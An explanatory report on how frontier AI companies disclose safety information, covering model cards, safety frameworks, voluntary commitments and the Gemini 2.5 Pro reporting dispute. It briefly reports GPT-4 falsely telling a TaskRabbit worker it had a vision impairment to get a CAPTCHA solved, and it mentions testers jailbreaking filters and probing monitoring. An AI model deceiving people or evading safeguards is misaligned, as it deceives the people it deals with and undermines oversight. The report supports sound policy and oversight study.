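# Transparency of Frontier AI Companies' Safety Information and Model Documentation

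## What AI companies can disclose, to whom and when

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best-known examples. These companies test their models for severe dangers, such as whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon or break into a computer network on its own. They decide what to release, and with what precautions, partly based on the results. Nearly all the evidence stays inside the company. Customers, governments and researchers learn about it mainly from documents the company writes about its own product.

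Companies produce several kinds of those documents and use the names for them inconsistently. Some are public, while others go only to a government office. Companies may share them weeks before the public can use a model, on the same day, or well afterwards.

### Tests, thresholds and safeguards

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful if someone wants it to. Testers may give the model exam questions or a simulated network to attack, or they may run an uplift study, which compares how far people get on a task with and without the model's help. The score depends a good deal on the testers' effort, since giving a model better tools or more time often reveals more ability.

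A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company's policy calls for further safeguards or a halt. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for makers of general-purpose AI, agree to define measurable tiers of risk, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. They also agree to leave a safety margin in case their tests understate what the model can do.

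A safeguard is a measure that makes harm less likely. A company can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, screen what users type and what the model returns, or give access only to vetted customers. Most of these safeguards make a dangerous ability harder to use but don't remove it, so testers also try to bypass them. A successful bypass is called a "jailbreak".

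### The documents

| Document | Question a reader brings to it | Main reader |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | What is this model for, how did it score and where does it fail? | Public |
| System card | How dangerous is this model with its safeguards in place, and why did the company release it? | Public |
| Safety framework | What will the company do if a model becomes dangerous? | Public |
| Risk report | How much danger do the company's models pose at present, and what is the argument for that estimate? | Public, often with a fuller version for outside reviewers |
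| Transparency report | What has the company released, when and for what uses? (California's SB 53 requires this one.) | Public |
| Model Report | Why does the company consider the risks of this model acceptable? | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Incident report | What went wrong, who suffered and what has the company done about it? | Regulators |

Model cards and system cards are not always clearly distinguished in practice. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, treats them as a single type of document, and some companies use "model card" for what others would call a system card. The distinction is still useful because a model card may cover only the trained model, whereas a system card also covers the filters, monitoring and access rules around it, and usually the tests for dangerous capabilities.

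A model card can be useful even when it doesn't address catastrophic risks. In November 2026, OpenAI released an image classifier that detects child sexual abuse material, with a model card that includes evaluation details. Until then, online platforms had relied on fewer than a handful of such classifiers, all of them opaque. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) argue in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that people who run child-safety systems have, for the first time, the information they need to use such a classifier as effectively as possible.

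For severe risks, a reader needs both the company's safety framework and the model's system card. In the framework, the company promises to add certain safeguards if a model is above a given threshold. Only the system card, or a similar document, can show outsiders whether the model is above the threshold and whether the company added the safeguards. Without the framework, readers would have the card's scores but wouldn't know which score should have stopped the release.

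All these documents also go out of date, because companies keep changing their models after release. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes a system card that a company would keep current, listing security flaws, hazards and their fixes across versions.

### Three readers

The public gets whatever the company posts on its website. Regulators can receive more information in confidence and ask follow-up questions. Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test a model or review the company's evidence, usually under a nondisclosure agreement. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, reviewed Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report in this way. Anthropic gave METR existing internal materials and answered its written and spoken questions, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). Government testing bodies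 such as the UK AI Security Institute can also act as evaluators, so the categories overlap a little.

An invented example shows how far the three versions of one result can differ. A company that has signed the EU Code tests its new model, Alder, on 200 questions about fixing failed laboratory work with dangerous viruses. Expert virologists get 40% right. Alder gets 52% right with its safeguards off, but only 3% with them on because it refuses nearly every question.

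The AI Office receives both scores, the experts' score, an account of how the company ran and marked the test and how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's ability, and at least five randomly chosen samples of questions and answers. It can ask for more samples. The company may redact information only if a national security law requires it to.

After releasing a model, signatories of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering) and the version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator with that access can run its own virology test and check whether the result is close to 52%. The company's procedure for handling such findings may not delay their publication by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases. Signatories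 can skip these arrangements for a model that qualifies as no riskier than one they have already assessed.

The company has to publish only a summary, and only to the extent needed to assess or reduce the risks. It may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Alder's summary might read, "The model exceeded expert performance on a virology test before mitigations, and we have applied additional safeguards." This is accurate, but it would be equally accurate if Alder had scored 41% or 95%, or if the test had consisted of ten questions, so readers can't tell what the score was or how long the test was.

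Incident reports also reach the government before the public. In California, companies send them to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must begin issuing anonymised annual reports by January 2027, according to *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, a summary of the bill by the law firm Fisher Phillips. The state learns within days which company's model was involved and what it did, but the annual reports do not name the company.

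### From training to general release

A model's life has roughly four stages, and a document could appear at any of them.

A company's safety framework already applies during training because it is a standing policy that isn't tied to any one model. Companies could also announce the start of a large training run or publish test results for partly trained models. They have a commercial motive not to, because announcing a run would alert competitors to an upcoming model.

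In the next stage, internal deployment, staff use the model inside the company, often to write code or do research on the next model. Outsiders see little of this stage unless a company lets them in, as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did when they gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a cross-company risk assessment. Charnock and colleagues, who mention that assessment, define internal deployment by how a company uses a model, so a model already on sale still counts if the company also uses it to shape its own research or infrastructure. They cite Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company used widely in-house late in its development, after a 24-hour window for testing whether the model would behave as intended. A company could issue a risk report at this stage, before any customer uses the model. Proposals for regular reports on unreleased models respond to how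 little outsiders can see of internal deployment.

The next stage is limited access, when a company lets selected customers or partners use the model. Restricting access is itself a safeguard, and it gives the company time to watch how people use the model. General release opens the model to anyone who signs up or pays. A system card can accompany either stage. SB 53 requires the transparency report before or at the same time as deployment, according to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

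After release, companies can disclose incident reports and updates to their documentation. Signatories of the EU Code revise a Model Report when something undermines their case that the risks are acceptable, for instance when they give the model new tools. They generally revise the reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

Publication lag measures how late the safety report comes. It is the number of days between a model's first availability to outsiders and the publication of its safety report:

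publication lag = date of the safety report − date of first outside availability

Suppose that Alder's makers begin to use it in-house on 2 February, open a preview to forty customers on 10 March, release it to everyone on 24 March and post the system card on 14 April. Counted from the preview, the system card lags by 35 days. A company that wanted a better number could count from general release and get 21, while a critic worried about internal use could count from 2 February and get 71. All three figures describe the same conduct, so a lag means little without its starting date. If the card had come out on 3 March, the lag from the preview would have been minus seven days.

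The measure has two limits for comparing companies. A model whose maker never publishes a report has no lag, so a table that omits such models makes the companies with the worst records look better than they should. The measure also covers only timing, so a company that posts two vague pages on release day scores zero and ranks ahead of one that posts two hundred careful pages a week later.

The lag can also depend on who the reader is. EU signatories must send the AI Office the full Model Report by the time they place a model on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the office judges that they are acting in good faith and they send an interim report first. If Alder's preview counted as placing the model on the market, the AI Office would have the complete results by 31 March, two weeks before the public saw a card.

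### Openness against security

Advocates of more disclosure point out that the company holds the evidence and also profits from the release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a structural conflict of interest: the firm racing to sell a model also judges whether it is too risky to sell, and safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. Publication does not remove that pressure, but it creates a written record that Charnock and colleagues argue outsiders can use to check the company's later claims and conduct.

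Lawmakers need the evidence to decide when to regulate. If they regulate now, they may lock in rules that do not work, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), calls this an evidence dilemma and presents SB 53 as a way out. In its account, companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, government bodies gain the means to check, and lawmakers use the accumulated material to inform the next law.

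Companies that withhold details cite misuse as their first reason. A complete account of a virology test also shows which steps novices fail and what kind of help gets them through, and some developers already withhold their analyses of chemical, biological and nuclear threats for this reason. Companies also cite security, because an attacker who knows exactly how their filters and monitors work knows what to avoid. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, might use the same information. A third reason is to protect trade secrets. The share of computing power that a company devotes to its own research, for example, reveals its strategy, and a sudden jump in that share might prompt rivals to speed up. In its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to publish test results and the reasoning behind major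 deployments, but reserves the right to redact or summarise them "to protect intellectual property or safety", as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

Avoiding embarrassment is another, less respectable reason to withhold information. Charnock and colleagues, drawing on METR, raise the related but more serious concern that a company required to publish whatever it finds may decide not to look very hard.

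The strength of these reasons depends on which detail would be disclosed. Charnock and colleagues separate alignment training, the methods that shape how a model behaves, from safeguards that catch particular violations. A description of the training will generally expose no specific weakness, but a description of a particular filter might. Likewise, the risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold the virology questions and Alder's answers to them. It is a weak reason to withhold the score, and hardly a reason to withhold the date of the test, the threshold that the company applied or the fact that a test took place.

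Truly sensitive details are usually handled by showing them to fewer people. Companies already give confidential material to financial auditors and prospective buyers under controlled terms. Brundage and colleagues want the same for AI safety, with the most sensitive items open only to part of an audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. (Several of the paper's co-authors work at organisations that assess AI models, so they have some stake in the idea.) There is evidence that this helps, from two cases in which a public summary would not have given testers enough to work with. Anthropic and OpenAI let British and American government testers probe non-public versions of their filters, and the testers found universal jailbreaks, which the companies used to strengthen the filters. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and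 found several new vulnerabilities.

Confidential review requires the public to trust a reviewer who depends on the company for access. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant this access through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the review. Charnock and colleagues admit that an outsider can hardly verify a report on internal models without access to those models, but they think companies have only weak incentives to mislead because a false statement stays on record. That seems optimistic, since a false statement on record harms a company only if someone outside it later gets to see the facts.

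## Model cards, system cards and the first promises to publish, 2018 to 2024

Public documentation of AI models grew out of research on unfair errors. In 2018 a developer could release a face detector or a text classifier without telling anyone how well it worked, or for whom. Researchers had found systematic biases in commercial models for face recognition, criminal justice and comment moderation, but only after those models were in use and people had complained. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that these systems made a disproportionate number of errors on darker-skinned women. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, cite her case and propose that every released model come with a one- to two-page record called a model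 card. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google.

### The original model card

The card has nine sections:

1. Model details: who built the model, when, which version it is, what type of model it is and under what licence people may use it.
2. Intended use, including the uses that the developer advises against.
3. Factors: the groups of people, the instruments (such as cameras) and the surroundings (such as poor light) that could change how well the model works.
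4. Metrics: which measures of performance the developer chose, and why.
5. Evaluation data: what the developer tested the model on.
6. Training data.
7. Quantitative analyses: the results, split by the factors above.
8. Ethical considerations, such as sensitive data and possible harms.
9. Caveats and recommendations.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" puts most weight on results broken down by group, because an average can hide a high error rate in one group. Suppose that a face detector fails on 5% of 900 photographs of younger people and on 30% of 100 photographs of older men. Its overall error rate is 7.5%, which might satisfy a buyer who would reject a 30% error rate for older men. Other industries had learned this after people were harmed. Crash testers introduced dummies with typically female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer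 serious head injuries in side impacts. Drugs that companies had tested only on men led to overdoses in women.

Mitchell and colleagues also want results for combinations of groups, such as older women or young Black men. They cite a failed lawsuit from 1976, in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company could not be discriminating because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories, even though the secretaries were white women and the factory workers were Black men.

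"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two example cards, one of which is for a smile detector. The detector's intended uses include adding cartoon smiles to photographs, finding the smiling pictures in a collection and describing images to blind people. The card lists emotion detection as an unsuitable use, because the people who labelled the photographs judged only whether a face appeared to smile. The test data came from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs.

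The card reports four error rates, two of which revealed problems. The false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that the detector misses, and the false discovery rate is the share of its "smiling" labels that are wrong. Across all the photographs, all four rates are between 4% and 14%. But the false discovery rate is much higher for older men than for other age and gender groups, so the detector often labels older men as smiling when they are not. Men as a whole also have a higher false negative rate. A buyer could conclude that the detector suits an app that collects "fun moments" from an album, where a few wrong pictures do no harm, but is a poor choice for a very mixed audience. A developer could try to improve it by training it on more pictures of older men.

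The card has no results by race or skin type because CelebA has no labels for either. This is a conspicuous gap, since skin type was central to Buolamwini's findings. The card lists the omission under its caveats, so readers can at least see that these differences were not tested.

The other example card covers two versions of a classifier for toxic comments. Version 1 performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 performed much more evenly. A card for version 1 would have misled anyone who used version 5, so Mitchell and colleagues want an updated card with every release.

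"Model Cards for Model Reporting" warns that a card's accuracy depends on its author's integrity, and says it is unlikely that cards will soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones. It therefore calls for other tools too, including third-party audits. Under its proposal, a company need not reveal proprietary training techniques, and if its training data is confidential, it can give only basic details, such as how the data divides among groups.

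### Datasheets, and the sections that developers leave empty

A model gets many of its faults from its data. Seven months before the model card paper, *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar document for datasets, modelled on the datasheets that come with electronic components. A dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it should be used for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. If the data concern people, the creators must also say whether those people knew about the collection and consented to it. When a model card shows that a face detector fails on dark skin, a datasheet may show that the training photographs included few dark-skinned people, which suggests a remedy.

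Gebru and colleagues opposed automating the creation of datasheets because they wanted the questions to make dataset creators think before collecting any data. They also did not claim that a datasheet proves what a dataset contains.

Many developers adopted the model card over the next four years, but few filled in all of it. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In October 2022 it held 74,970 models, of which 32,111 (about 43%) had a card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

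| Section | Share of all 32,111 cards with this section | Share of cards for the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Liang and colleagues found actual results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections. Combined with the 15.4% above, this implies that about one card in 25 had an evaluation section with results. Those results tended to be averages over a whole test set, so developers had mostly dropped the feature that Mitchell and colleagues cared about most.

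The situation was not improving either. The shares of cards with training and environmental sections were rising, but the other sections were becoming rarer. Much of the growth in environmental sections came from tools that build models automatically, which had written 542 of the 639. Gebru and colleagues might not have approved of this automation, but it led developers on Hugging Face to report something they otherwise almost never reported.

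The true figures for 2022 may be somewhat higher than the table suggests, because a keyword search can miss sections with unusual headings. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names across 100 Hugging Face cards and the documents for five frontier models. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. Developers' priorities look similar in this newer sample. More than 90% of the 100 cards covered the model's architecture, while about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially.

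Liang and colleagues also tested whether a good card attracts users. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards appeared with those of 92 similar models that got no new card, and found a moderate increase. Three weeks is short, and the makers of the most famous models hardly need a card to attract customers. But the experiment does show that a basic card takes little time to write, so lack of time is a poor excuse for not having one.

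### GPT-4 and the turn to risk testing

On Hugging Face, about three model cards in four described the training and only one in six described the limitations. Frontier developers came to do the opposite. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covered limitations and risks at length but disclosed almost nothing about how the company had built the model. OpenAI withheld the architecture (including the model's size), the hardware, the amount of computing power, the dataset construction and the training method. The report said only that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard design for language models, and that OpenAI had trained it on public and licensed data, then refined it using human feedback.

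OpenAI gave two reasons for the omissions: "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It said it planned to show further technical details to third parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness. Readers couldn't tell which reason applied to which omission. It is easier to see why a rival would want to know the model's size, for example, than how a terrorist would use it.

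The report ended with a system card that covered twelve areas of risk, from false statements and privacy to cyberattacks and weapons. GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, and that month OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to attack it, a kind of testing called red-teaming. More than 50 took part. The system card compared an early version that had few safeguards with the released version, to show how much difference the safeguards made. When asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, the early version offered several ideas and the released version refused.

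The testers put the same questions about weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, sometimes by several hours, and OpenAI concluded that it would be most useful to people without scientific training. But its answers were often vague, impractical or wrong, and the testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances. OpenAI did not say how many questions the testers used or what result would have stopped the release.

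The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and gather money and other resources. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, setting up a language model on a new server and hiring people online for small jobs. In one exchange, GPT-4 asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

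ARC found the model ineffective at replicating itself, but OpenAI acknowledged the test's weaknesses. ARC had access only to earlier versions, which it could not train further for the task. The final version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the released model, and do its own training on it, before anyone could judge it reliably. OpenAI released GPT-4 without this further testing, but the system card at least let outsiders see that the most alarming question was still open on release day.

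OpenAI also acknowledged that most of the testers had ties to English-speaking Western countries, that it had picked the examples to illustrate particular harms, and that the card was not comprehensive.

The form of GPT-4's documentation has stayed in use, although the model is long out of date and its test results don't apply to current models. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the documentation for GPT-5, released in 2025, and found that it covered red-teaming by several outside organisations, assessments of biological risk and tests for deception.

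### What seven companies promised the White House

OpenAI chose on its own to publish a system card in March 2023. On 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to voluntary commitments that included public reports, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the eight commitments. The first and sixth matter most for disclosure.

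The sixth commitment is to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should cover the safety evaluations, the limitations that affect how people should use the model, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies need to publish evaluations of dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". Each company judges for itself what is responsible and which releases are significant. The word "public" excludes any model that a company uses only in-house.

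The first commitment is to "internal and external red-teaming" of models, covering biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, tool use, self-replication and bias. The companies agreed to use independent experts, but did not promise them a minimum amount of time or access, or the right to publish their findings. ARC's limited test of GPT-4 would probably have met this commitment.

The commitments apply only to generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. It is unclear whether "current" refers to July 2023 or to the time of each new model's release. The list of named models favours the fixed date, which would mean the promise covers nearly every flagship model since then. If the frontier instead moves with the market, the promise covers only models more powerful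 than everything already released, and a company in second place would not have to publish a report.

The sixth commitment also sets no deadline for the reports, so a company that publishes late can argue that it has not broken the commitment. But the introduction mentions making test results public as part of a duty to ensure that products are safe "before introducing them to the public", so a critic can fairly argue that the report should come no later than the release.

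Nobody can enforce these commitments. Fortune (2023) noted on the day they were announced that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The White House presented them as a first step towards binding rules, and the companies intended to keep to them until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect.

Britain also relied on requests. The government encouraged companies to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. At the summit, four major developers agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make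 voluntary safety commitments*. This account is second-hand and describes a single moment, but it gave some reason to doubt that companies would keep the next set of voluntary promises.

### What sixteen companies promised in Seoul

The UK government first published the next set of commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 21 May 2024, at the time of a summit it co-hosted with South Korea. Four more companies signed in February 2025. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) named them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai.

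The original sixteen were the seven companies that had made the White House commitments, plus Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. The AGORA archive keeps an unofficial copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which has eight numbered clauses.

Public reporting comes up twice. In the introduction, the companies affirm a list of "current best practices" that largely repeats the White House commitments. It includes the promise to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and appropriate uses, but omits the White House's list of what a report should contain. Clause VII promises "public transparency on the implementation" of the previous six clauses, which cover assessing risks, setting thresholds, choosing safeguards and assigning responsibility within the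 company.

Clause VII also lets a company withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". This is stricter than a plain exemption for trade secrets, because the company has to weigh its own interest against the public's. However, the company makes that judgment itself and does not have to show anyone the result.

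The signatories "should still share" the more detailed information with trusted actors, including the government of the country where they have their headquarters, "as appropriate". A Chinese or American company could therefore comply by sharing it with its own government and none of the others at the summit. The wording leaves open which information should go to which actors, a question Belfield (2025) takes up in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*

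Under clause I, companies should consider "results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", such as those by independent evaluators and home governments. This is less demanding than commissioning a test. The best practices include external red-teaming, but without the detail in the White House text. In clause VIII, the companies agree to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing risks. A company that involves no outsiders can keep this promise only by saying so, which is why PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* later based a complaint against Google on the clause.

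The commitments cover general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This is broader than the White House scope in one respect, because it includes models that only equal the best. The threshold also rises as the best models improve, so a company whose model is a little behind can argue that the commitments don't apply to it.

In Seoul, each company agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025, but the companies set no deadline for reports on individual models. Clause I requires a risk assessment before deployment but sets no date for publishing the results. A signatory could therefore publish its framework on time, release a model and publish the safety results months later without missing a deadline.

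Enforcement had not advanced since the White House commitments. In July 2025, a member of the British Parliament asked how the government was making sure that companies kept their commitments. The minister Feryal Clark answered that it expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that the AI Security Institute was in discussions with the major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). She mentioned no penalty, and the commitments don't include one.

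### The first safety frameworks

By the time of the Seoul summit, companies had safety frameworks to copy. METR had proposed the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

A framework consists of if-then statements: if a model reaches a capability threshold, the company adds the safeguards it has named, and if those aren't ready, it stops. To choose the thresholds, the company first works out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. The GPT-4 system card described what the testers had found, but OpenAI had not committed beforehand to act on any particular finding.

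The version of OpenAI's framework quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before it deploys the model. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development as well, whether or not it plans to release the model.

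Other companies set different thresholds. Anthropic's lower threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. On a literal reading, a model that gives dangerous help would not meet Meta's test if people could already get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline rules out that argument. The same test score could therefore require one company to act but not another.

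The early frameworks contained firmer promises about testing than about publication. METR compared those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in August 2024 and found that all three companies said they intended to explore accountability mechanisms, such as oversight by third parties or boards, which gave outsiders little to hold them to. OpenAI's promise to publish test results, with the right to redact them, comes from a later version of its framework. The most important disclosure in the early frameworks was the thresholds, because outsiders could compare a company's conduct with a rule it had written in advance.

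By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, and METR had checked which elements each one contained. (Companies have since revised some of these documents.)

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights (the files that make up the trained model) | 11 | Naver |
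| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Efforts to draw out a model's full ability in tests | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Process for updating the policy | 12 | None |

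Some of these gaps seem inconsistent with the Seoul commitments. In clause II the companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but METR found no capability thresholds in three of the frameworks. In clause IV they agreed, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model" whose risks they cannot keep below the thresholds. But four of the frameworks have no conditions for halting development, and three have none for halting deployment. The companies have a partial defence, because under the Seoul text they can define thresholds by estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use a model, as well as by capabilities.

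METR's table also records only whether an element is present. For instance, it counts xAI's framework as having thresholds, but xAI describes them as measures it "may utilize". The frameworks also cover different risks. Cohere's deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code, while most of the others concentrate on biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

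All twelve companies had signed the Seoul commitments. By METR's count, the other eight of the twenty signatories had no framework: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai. METR had listed the same twelve companies in March 2025, a month after the deadline, and added no others in the next nine months. The number may have grown during 2026, since SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

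## Models released before their safety reports in 2025

The Seoul signatories had a deadline for publishing a safety framework but none for reporting on each model. In 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI each let the public use a major new model or tool before publishing a safety report on it, and OpenAI declined to write one for GPT-4.1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caused the biggest dispute, with campaigners and British lawmakers accusing the company of breaking its promises.

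### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, which anyone could use for free. The company said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" but published nothing about safety testing.

When Fortune asked about the missing report, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, replied on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that more safety information and model cards were "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether the British or American government's testing institute had examined the model. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that Google had still not published a card a week later.

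On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not yet published a model card because the release was "experimental". As TIME later recounted, she said that Google uses such releases to try out a model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it before the production launch. Google would wait until that launch to publish a card describing the tests it had already run. But the release was not limited in practice, because by 3 April Google had opened the model to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions.

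The card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Google launched a "Preview" version the same day, which PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* describes as essentially the same model. Fortune counted six pages in the card and TIME counted eight, with only a brief section on safety tests. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager". He suggested that Google might have released the model before finishing its safety tests, or might have adopted a policy of withholding the results until every user had access, according to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Doshi's account fits the second explanation, but outsiders could not check it.

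On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific evaluations. The company concluded that the model showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. Google published a longer report in late June. PauseAI complained that none of the reports up to then named the testers or stated whether governments had taken part.

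On 29 August, PauseAI's British branch released an open letter to Google signed by 60 British parliamentarians from several parties, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. The signatories accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they wanted Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible, and to publish safety reports on a set timeline. They also wanted it to name the government agencies and independent organisations that test each model, and to say exactly when they tested it.

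Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments. A spokesperson said its models undergo safety checks during development, "including by UK AISI [the UK's AI Security Institute] and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone them too. Google then told TIME that the outside experts had included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that the institute had received the model only after its release on 25 March.

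Anyone who read only the first statement would probably have assumed that the institute tested the model before its release. Testers who receive a model after release can still find flaws for the company to fix, but they can't affect the decision to release it.

Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI's British branch, told TIME that his group focused on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but that apparent violations by other companies concerned him too.

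### Did Google break the Seoul commitments?

Google had advertised that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat its rivals, so it would be hard for the company to argue that the commitments did not apply to the model. The dispute is about what Google had to publish and by when.

Google's clearest failure was under clause VIII, the promise to explain how outsiders, including governments, help to assess a model's risks. Reporters asked Google about government testing in April, and it did not answer until August. PauseAI calls this an explicit violation. Google's best defence is that the clause sets no deadline and doesn't require a company to name testers for each model, so a general description of its process might be enough. But the phrase "third-party external testers" does not explain how the testers took part or whether they included a government. On an ordinary reading, Google failed to keep this commitment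 for about five months, then partly made up for it by answering a journalist.

Whether Google broke Clause I is less clear. The clause requires companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and Google says it did so. PauseAI claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of the clause by publishing late and leaving external testing out of the first model card. PauseAI also quotes the clause without the words "internal and" before "external evaluations", which makes it seem stricter about outside testing than it is in AGORA's full text.

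PauseAI made that case before Google admitted when the British institute had received the model. The admission strengthens the case, because Google cannot have used the institute's findings in a decision it had already made. It still doesn't prove a breach, because the other three organisations may have tested the model earlier. The Seoul text also contains no promise to the British institute, and the clause mentions a company's home government, which for Google is the American one.

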